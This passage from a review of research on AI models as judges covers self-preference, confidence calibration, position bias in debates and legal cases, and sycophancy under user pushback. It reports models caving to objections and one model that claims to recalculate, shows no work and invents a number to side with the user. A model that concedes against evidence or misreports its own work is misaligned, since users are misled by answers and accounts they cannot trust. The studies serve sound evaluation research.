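| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | 2.94 | 90% |
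| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 0.32 | 19% |

The number of places gained is hard to compare between models because they start from different ranks. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could gain at most about one place, and it gained nearly all of that. GPT-5.6 Sol started at about 4.7, so it could gain about 3.7 places. The win rate alone is also misleading. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 19% of its rivals' answers, but it still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

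Scores and rankings can also suggest opposite conclusions about whether a model favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. But it was a strict grader, and when it ranked the answers, it placed its own above 94% of the competing answers.

Self-preference was about as strong when the judges had no scoring criteria (1.26 places). In another test, the eight models held simulated consultations with a patient and ranked the transcripts. Self-preference there averaged 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation.

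The study shows that judges rate their own answers more highly than other models do, but not that these ratings are wrong, because the blinded review by physicians was incomplete. A judge that favours thorough answers, whichever model wrote them, may also write thorough answers and therefore rank its own first. Ansari and colleagues found that longer answers generally ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length. They did not test whether each judge also favoured other models' answers that resembled its own.

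Even with a reliable human standard, if a model preferred its own report to a better one written by a person, that alone would not be evidence of favouritism. A model that can't recognise good research might be just as likely to prefer another model's weak report.

### Recognising one's own work, and hearing that it is one's own

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the self-preference that remains. One is self-recognition. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. The other is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues argued the same year that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability, as they naturally do to their own.

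Roytburg and colleagues' control weakens the evidence for self-recognition. When they repeated the experiment with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own. The original correlation could still hold, but in this repeat they found no harmful preference for the models' own work for self-recognition to explain.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Even without any text, a simple statistical method could identify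 which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

In blind ratings, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Much of this reflected quality, as most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings.

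Leaving out judges after seeing their ratings can bias the result, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten judges, allowing the effect to differ between them. They again found no significant self-preference on average. This counts against familiarity as a general explanation of self-preference, since each model's selections should have been familiar to it. But the selections may have left too faint a trace for the judges to detect, and familiarity with a style of writing could still matter.

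The researchers then labeled each selection for the judges as either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The table gives the average ratings.

| Real source | Label "your own selection" | Label "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by 0.43 points, and the answer's real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings to answers labeled as their own. Compared with their blind ratings, six of them raised their ratings for answers labeled as their own and lowered them for answers labeled as another's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for answers labeled as another's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for answers labeled as its own. The effect resembles ownership bias, in which a model is more confident in an answer that appears in the assistant's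 part of a conversation.

In a second test, which used research proposals, the effect was smaller and less uniform. The "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

In the medical study, by contrast, showing the names of the models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The label "your own selection" identifies the source to any judge, while a name does so only for a judge that knows which model it is. Names may also lead a judge to rank a famous rival higher because of its reputation. Hiding names is a weak safeguard, because judges in the medical study favored their own answers even when names were hidden. Avoiding the words "your own" is easy and removes a bias that Chae and colleagues could produce at will.

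### How well a judge's probabilities match the outcomes

A judge can give a probability with its verdict, such as a 70% chance that response A is better. If these probabilities were well calibrated, a user could accept the confident verdicts and check the others, or let the judge decline to choose when its probability is near 50%.

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one with a subtle error. The table shows six of the judges, with accuracy measured when they stated their confidence along with the verdict.

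| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance on these pairs, but its confidence was typically around 90%. The two weakest results need caution because random choices between two options would be right half the time. An accuracy of 20% therefore means either that the errors misled the judge or that something went wrong in collecting or scoring its replies. Tian and colleagues do not explain this result. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were also heavily overconfident, so the general pattern does not depend on the two judges with the weakest results.

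Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for six of the eight judges that had both figures. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same for GPT-5, using 7,000 pairs of responses, almost all written by Llama models, with reference scores to show which was better. The average calibration error was 0.12 when GPT-5 stated the probability that one response was better than the other, and 0.27 when Landesberg used token probabilities.

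An error of 0.12 is still large for close comparisons. Landesberg looked at pairs of responses that GPT-5 had scored equally when rating each one separately. When GPT-5 compared them directly, it chose the better response 66% of the time if the reference scores were close and 94% if they were far apart. A judge whose probabilities are off by 12 points on average can easily make a verdict with a 66% chance of being right seem reliable.

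Better calibration may not change which answer a judge picks. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges with a correction that kept the responses in the same order. The scores' correlation with the reference scores improved by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best of four responses, because the top-ranked response stayed the same. Such a correction can still help a user decide how far to trust the top response.

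Seeing other judges' opinions can make a model's verdicts more accurate or less accurate. Tian and colleagues gave each model the verdicts, confidence and explanations of several judges and asked it to decide. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 77% to 86%, and its ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. GPT-4o stayed at 50% and became slightly more overconfident, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 77% to 69%. A simple majority vote among the judges was right 80% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did after seeing the judges' opinions.

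## Judging two opposed positions without an answer key

People also ask models which side is stronger in disputes where nobody can look up the right verdict, such as whether a country should tax carbon or trade permits, or who should win a lawsuit that divided the court. Researchers can't measure accuracy on such questions, so they can't measure calibration directly. But when verdicts contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

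### Three consistency tests

If exactly one side can win, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the advocate of a carbon tax an 80% chance of winning a debate and, when asked separately, gives the opponent 70%. Its average confidence is 75%, but only one of the two can win, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points whoever wins:

overconfidence = (c₁ + c₂) / 2 − 50%

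Here c₁ and c₂ are the two stated chances.

A judge must also reach the same verdict whichever position it reads first. Suppose it chooses a tax over permits when it reads the case for the tax first, but chooses permits when it reads the case for permits first. It has picked whichever came first. A general tendency to favour one place in the order is called position bias. If each pair of positions has one right verdict and reversing the order changes the verdict for 30% of pairs, at least 15% of all the verdicts are wrong, because exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong.

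Finally, a judge's preferences must not form a cycle. A judge that prefers a tax to permits, and permits to subsidies, should prefer a tax to subsidies. If it prefers subsidies to a tax, no ranking of the three policies fits its verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, on average.

A judge can pass all three tests and still give wrong verdicts. For example, a judge that always chose the longer text with 100% confidence would pass. Its two probabilities, 100% and 0%, would add up to 100%, its choice would not depend on the order, and it could never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The tests can establish a minimum number of errors, but they can't rule out others.

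### Debaters that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, checked whether two opposing debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 100%. Ten models debated six motions, such as whether to cap an individual shareholder's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15%. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it bet from 0 to 100 to express its chance of winning. In each round, debaters could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not the one their opponent was writing.

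The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt said that the copy was equally competent.

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates in which both closing bets were above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
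| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, bets shown to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Half of all debaters must lose, so an average closing bet of 83.3% means they were overconfident by 33 percentage points on average. In every debate between different models, both sides' closing bets were above 50%.

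Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the problem when they call two bets above 75% a logical impossibility. Each debater had seen its own closing speech but not its opponent's, and two people with different information can both have good reason to expect to win. The averages are firmer evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated debaters' bets would average about 50% over many debates, whatever each debater knew. The increase in average confidence is also hard to justify. A weak reply from one side may rightly raise the other side's confidence, but it should also lower the first side's, so the average should stay the same.

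When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the opening bets averaged 50.0%, but they varied by model. OpenAI's o3-mini bet 50% every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%. About half of the later increase came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started well below 50%. Still, stating the odds lowered the bets far more than saying that the opponent was an identical copy, even though that implies the same odds.

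The paper is unclear about whether the models were told their odds in the condition with visible bets. According to the main text they were not, but the printed prompt includes the sentence about a 50% chance. If the models received the printed prompt, that sentence did not keep bets near 50% once the opponent could see them.

### Other explanations for the high bets

If a strong model is right to bet high on beating a weak one, the weak one should bet low, so differences in ability can't justify an average bet above 50%. The bets were also too high when models faced identical copies of themselves.

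One side of the motion may have been easier to defend. In debates between different models, a jury of six AI judges awarded 71.7% of wins to the side opposing the motion. If that advantage was real, a model opposing the motion could rightly bet 72% against its own copy, which should then bet 28%. Each copy's chance of winning would then average 50% over the two roles. The averages in the table include both roles equally, so an uneven motion can't explain them. The jury was unreliable, reaching a unanimous verdict in only 38.3% of debates, and Prasad and Nguyen did not base their main findings on it.

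The assigned role is a more serious complication. The rebuttal instructions called for a passage on "Why We Win", and the model placed its bet right after writing the speech, so a high bet may partly reflect the job of defending a side. When the prompt also included an instruction to consider why the opponent could win, the average bet of identical copies rose by 3.1 points over the debate, compared with 11.1 points under the ordinary prompt. Their opening bets were still too high, at 67%. People who argue for a side show a similar tendency. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

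A bet is also not quite a probability, because the rules did not make a model's best bet equal to its chance of winning, and so were not a proper scoring rule. The winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser lost its bet. If this meant that the winner gained an amount equal to its own bet, a model with a 51% chance of winning should have bet 100. If the winner only got its own stake back, every model should have bet nothing, because a larger bet could increase its losses but not its winnings.

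Some models bet strategically. One wrote in its private notes that it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". In an automated check, 94.4% of the bets in debates between different models matched the debater's private reasoning, although most of that reasoning contained no number to compare with the bet. Strategy therefore probably explains little of the overconfidence, but the figure of 33 points is less certain than the finding that both sides expected to win.

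The debates took place between February and May 2025 and used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Overconfidence was unrelated to a model's size, its benchmark results or whether it was a reasoning model, so it is hard to predict from this study how current models would bet.

### Reversing the arguments in a legal case

Debate motions are artificial, but courts regularly have to choose between two defensible positions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could reach either verdict.

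Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. The researchers chose them because early tests suggested that they differed in persuasiveness. Twenty AI judges, mostly the same ten models set to use more or less reasoning, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and named the winner.

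To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials with arguments by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. This changed nothing of legal importance, but the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Change possible from random variation | Chose the party listed first |
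|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | up to 15% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17% | up to 13% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | up to 6% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 31% | up to 24% | 58% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | up to 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | up to 40% | 51% |

The third column estimates how often a judge's verdict would change between two runs even if the order stayed the same. When Suttle and Lillis repeatedly asked for verdicts without giving any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of cases. The 11% of verdicts it changed when the order changed may therefore be random variation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict about three times as often as random variation would explain. The estimate is rough because adding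 arguments may make verdicts more or less stable. Running each prompt twice in the same order would have given a better comparison.

Seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant position bias, two towards the party presented first and five towards the party presented second. GPT-5 nano had no such bias overall, although it changed its verdict most often when the order was reversed. In some cases it chose whichever party came first, and in others whichever came second. A judge may therefore pick each position half the time and still depend heavily on the order.

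These figures may understate the problem for evenly matched arguments. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differed more in persuasiveness than any other pair of advocates, so the judges were comparing the arguments with the clearest difference in quality. A user can ask for a verdict with the arguments in each order and treat a change in the verdict as a reason to withhold judgement.

### Judges that resist persuasion and judges that can't compare

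A good judge responds to arguments but does not simply reward the better advocate. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to the sides at random. If the quality of the arguments had no effect, each advocate would win about half the time. Persuadability for a pair of advocates is the distance from that result:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

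If one advocate wins 75% of the trials, the judge's score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the advocates were most unevenly matched, the more persuasive one won 63% to 91% of the time. Judges from several companies favoured GPT-5.1's arguments, so self-preference can't be the general explanation.

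A judge may score low because arguments rarely change its verdict, or because it can't identify the better argument. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score. But when it first decided a case without arguments and was then shown only an argument for the other side, it changed its verdict 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 17% to 19% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% to 11%. A single argument usually changed GPT-5 nano's verdict, so it probably scored low because it couldn't compare two competing arguments.

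The content of the arguments seems to have mattered at least slightly. Two advocates each argued against a copy of itself before four judges, and only one copy had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won 51% to 68% of the trials across the eight comparisons, but only one result was statistically significant. Some judges also responded to the number of separate points each side made. Qwen3 8B with reasoning chose the side with more points 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 43% to 45% of the time.

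Human experts did not provide a clear standard for deciding which judges were right. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.116, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The AI judges may have responded to qualities that the graduates considered unimportant. With only two experts, who often disagreed, the study can't show whose preferences were better.

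### Order effects in people

Some AI safety researchers propose using debates to help people supervise AI systems. Two models argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and developers use the verdict in training. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) tested this idea in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories whose culprit was known. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose who was guilty.

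Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the second case, they chose the first speaker the other 59% of the time, so they favoured the first speaker about six times in ten whether or not that speaker was right.

However, the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The side that spoke first may simply have had more convincing evidence. To separate the effect of speaking order from that of the evidence, researchers would have to swap the speakers within a story, as Suttle and Lillis did with the parties to a lawsuit.

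The study's main result avoids this weakness because it compared versions of the same debates. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments, and separately the other's, to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary uses of these techniques may have a smaller effect.

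### Circular preferences and probabilities that do not fit together

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, looked for circles in the verdicts of eight small open models. The models compared news summaries and chatbot replies, and the researchers counted the circles among all groups of three:

cycle rate = number of circles / number of groups of three

When the models judged how engaging the chatbot replies were, the average cycle rate was 0.44, well above the 0.25 expected from random verdicts. Each message had six replies, which form 20 groups of three. With one verdict per pair, at most 8 of those groups can be circular, a rate of 0.40, so the reported rate seems to include contradictions between the two orders of a pair. If both orders count, a judge that picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time would have a rate of about 0.43, which suggests that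 part of the apparent circular preference may be position bias.

Probabilities can also conflict without producing a circle. Qian and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. It gives each response a strength s and calculates the chance that A beats B as:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A has a 70% chance of beating B, and B has a 70% chance of beating C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A has an 84% chance of beating C. A judge that gives A only a 60% chance against C still ranks the three in a consistent order, but no set of strength scores in the model can produce all three probabilities.

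To test whether the judges' probabilities added useful information beyond their choices, Qian and colleagues ranked the news summaries twice, once from the probabilities and once from only which summary won each comparison. For six of the eight judges, the ranking based only on wins agreed slightly better with human scores.

The researchers also developed a method that estimates each judge's weight from the judges' comparisons alone. On the news summaries, judges with more weight produced fewer circles (correlation 0.90) and agreed more closely with human scores (0.72). Consistency is therefore some evidence that a judge is good, although eight judges are a small sample. But the judges may share a bias, such as a preference for long responses. Qian and colleagues point out that, without an independent record of the truth, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct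 minority.

### Questions on which people disagree

Even a perfectly consistent choice of one side may be misleading when people are divided and neither side has settled the question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected such questions from ten datasets. They include moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific questions such as "Are there parallel universes?", and matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the paper generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people agreed.

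Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions directly and could reply that a question was debatable. They also judged pairs of short texts that defended opposite answers, and could declare a tie. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but all of them favored one side more often when they compared two texts.

However, a judge could prefer a well-argued case for parallel universes without endorsing that position, because the prompt told the judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers such as "Yes" and "No", it gave both very low scores and was extremely neutral. This suggests that many of its preferences depended on the arguments and not just on the position. The texts also came from another copy of the same model, which may have argued one side better than the other.

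In another test, the judges read three-round debates before choosing a side. The share of ties barely changed when different models debated, and Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters write. The share of ties alone can't establish this, because a judge could declare ties equally often after two sets of debates but favour opposite sides in the remaining cases.

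For questions with recorded human answers, the researchers compared the split in people's answers with the split in each judge's verdicts over repeated runs. The judges that chose the same side most consistently matched the human split least well. If 55% of people say yes to a moral dilemma and 45% say no, a judge that says yes every time agrees with the majority but doesn't reflect the disagreement.

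A tie is not always the right verdict. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a question is open, and give the example of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures.

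## How commitment and pushback change a model's verdict

A model that compares two positions side by side usually hasn't committed to either. In a conversation, it has often already given an answer when the user objects, and it can then make two opposite errors. It may keep its answer just because it gave it, although that is no new evidence that the answer is right. Or it may drop the answer just because someone objected, even if the objection contains no argument and comes from someone who is often wrong.

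### Deciding again with the first answer shown or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in one experiment. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured its confidence as the token probability of its choice, after a temperature adjustment that improved calibration.

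A second prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described another model, stated that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%, and gave its answer as the same, the opposite or "xx". The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. The tested model then made a final choice.

A language model has no memory of an earlier prompt unless the new prompt includes its text. The "xx" therefore removed all trace of the first answer, which can't be done with human participants.

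Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden, and showing the answer reduced this to 13.1%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

Some changes to hidden answers come from randomness in sampling, so keeping a visible answer is not always a mistake. The confidence figures are clearer evidence of error. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports it in experiments on 19 models, using tasks adapted from studies of people.

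To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones, so it was not just copying.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. This fits the ownership bias in confidence ratings, although the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer seem less reliable. If anything, seeing another model's answer should have more effect, because it is at least some evidence, while seeing its own answer adds little to what a model can work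 out again.

### How much opposing advice should count

Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses answer a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing a. If a is right, the adviser had a 70% chance of choosing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that b is right:

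0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

The model's confidence in b should fall by 17 points, but b is still the better choice. If the adviser had chosen b instead, the model's confidence should have risen by 10 points, to 0.56 / 0.62, or 90%. Even an ideal judge would react more strongly to the opposing advice in this case, so a larger fall than rise is not in itself a sign of bias. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the ideal change for the same question and advice.

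When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, and supporting advice changed it by 1.10 times the ideal amount. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the ideal size would take confidence from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch to the less likely answer.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the ratio is undefined for advice with 50% accuracy, where the ideal change is zero, and can become very large just above that level. The evidence of the error is also clearest at 50% accuracy, where advice on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Gemma still changed most of its hidden answers after such advice when its initial confidence was below 77%.

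The table shows how often three models changed their first answer, and how far their final confidence in it was from the ideal.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a visible answer after opposing advice | 39% | 39% | 84% |
| Changed a hidden answer after opposing advice | 85% | 74% | 88% |
| Confidence error, visible answer, no advice | +21 points | +14 points | +14 points |
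| Confidence error, hidden answer, opposing advice | −30 points | −34 points | −31 points |
| Confidence error, visible answer, opposing advice | +9 points | +1 point | −25 points |

A model can make both errors, and they may offset each other. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was nearly ideal on average when it saw both its own answer and opposing advice, but only because an unjustified rise from seeing the answer cancelled an excessive fall from the advice. The errors did not cancel in GPT-4o, which changed 0.7% of its visible answers when it got no advice and 84% when the advice opposed them.

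The reasoning model o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (18% compared with 43%). The researchers could not measure its confidence because OpenAI did not provide the model's token probabilities.

### The same two arguments, side by side or as a rebuttal

The adviser in that experiment gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models full arguments and varied how the arguments were presented. Eight models first answered multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. For each model, the researchers selected questions that another model had answered differently, so that the model's own answer was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the other model's answer was always right.

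In one condition, the model saw the question and both arguments in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one. In the other, its own argument was already in the conversation, and the user replied with the rival argument. The researchers also tried shorter and more casual rebuttals. The table shows how often, on average, the models accepted the rival answer.

| How the rival answer reached the model | First answer right | First answer wrong |
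|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% |
| Formal rebuttal with only the answer | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The models accepted the same argument more often when it came as a rebuttal. When the first answer was right, the acceptance rate rose from 13% to 24% for GPT-4.1 and from 43% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and its rate fell from 36% to 27%.

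Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side comparison as the most reliable way to correct a model, but its advantage in accuracy is small. With half of the first answers right, and assuming that models otherwise kept their first answer, the averages work out to a right final answer in about 62% of cases after a side-by-side comparison and 61% after a full rebuttal. The rebuttal mainly made models more willing to switch, whichever answer was right. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the criterion with little change in sensitivity.

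More reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. In a sample of 319 pairs that another model scored for quality, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher on average than the original arguments, and failed ones scored lower.

Wording had the largest effect. The models accepted "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time and the formal answer-only rebuttal 24.1% of the time, although neither message contained any reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3 the rates were 83% and 8%. The researchers attribute the gap to casual assertiveness, but the messages differed in more than tone. The formal rebuttal included a request to assess "reasoning" that was missing and to take the model's earlier analysis into account. A model could also treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction.

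### Corrections, concessions and noise

Many tests of sycophancy report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after an objection. The model may change an answer because it checks its work and finds a mistake, or because it gives in to the user. The change may also be noise, if the model would have answered differently when asked again without an objection.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated answer changes caused by pushback from those that would have happened anyway, in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a conversation containing a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback and a request for a final answer, then replayed it without the pushback. They subtracted the rate of changed answers without pushback from the rate with it. The subtraction matters for models with unstable answers. On hard arithmetic questions,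 Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted all of those changes as sycophancy.

The arithmetic questions had known answers. In each, a short program updated two numbers over many rounds, and the model had to say whether one of them ended above or below a threshold. Two models both often changed their answers, but they did so in different ways.

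After pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the numbers again. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite objections. When it showed calculations after these objections, it ended with the right answer 85% to 94% of the time. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, the rate at which the model changed its answer rose by 51 percentage points more for wrong answers than for right ones.

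Haiku 4.5 mostly conceded. When the user gave the same opinion, the rate at which Haiku changed its answer rose by 16.5 points more for right answers than for wrong ones, and it switched sides in 98% of the replies that showed no calculations. In one case, the correct number after 54 rounds was 87, below the threshold of 93.5. Haiku miscalculated it as 93 but still correctly answered "smaller". When the user favoured "larger", Haiku said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation, gave the value as 94 and changed its answer to "larger".

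The form of the objection also determined which models looked sycophantic. On 240 moral questions, each asking whether an action was wrong or acceptable, the researchers compared an opposing opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong") with a plain denial ("I don't think your answer is right"). Because there were only two possible verdicts, both objections implied the same one. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the rate at which models changed their verdicts.

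| Model | Opposing opinion | Plain denial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings for resistance to opinions and resistance to denials were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). Sonnet 4.6 would appear far more resistant than Sonnet 5 on a benchmark that used only opinions, and far less resistant on one that used only denials.

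The newest models in the study differed widely in how they responded to an opposing opinion. Claude Opus 5 was essentially unaffected, and GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of 24,000 answers in the main test. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of change rose by about 14 points, and Sonnet 5's rose by even more. Opinions had the most influence on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided, but they also changed some verdicts that had been consistent. For example, Sonnet 5 said 21 times out of 21 that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then switched to "wrong" after the user disagreed.

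Most of the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so these figures may overstate how often people would see a model change its verdict. The moral questions had no answer key, so refusing to change a verdict on them is not necessarily good judgement. The main arithmetic test could have shown whether Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra accept valid corrections, but neither took part in it.

The same study also found the opposite error. For some moral questions, the researchers inserted a verdict into the conversation as the model's own, choosing one that the model reached in only a minority of its attempts. Fresh attempts would have given the other verdict 79% of the time, but nine models moved away from the inserted verdict only about 42% of the time, even though nobody had supported it. When the verdict came with a rationale written by the model, the figure fell to about 31%.

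Written reasoning can make a model less responsive to pushback, whether its answer is right or wrong. In a test of Sonnet 4.6, the researchers inserted a calculation with one error that led to a wrong answer. A plain denial had 29 points less effect with this calculation than with the wrong answer alone. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the error 57% of the time.

### When "Are you sure?" helps

Asking for a second look can improve accuracy only if the model corrects enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones it drops. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, writes this as a formula. If a is the first accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped, then:

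change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback raises accuracy when a, the model's initial accuracy, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, so the same follow-up question can raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one.

Lee challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again.

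| Model and test | Longest reply | First accuracy | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
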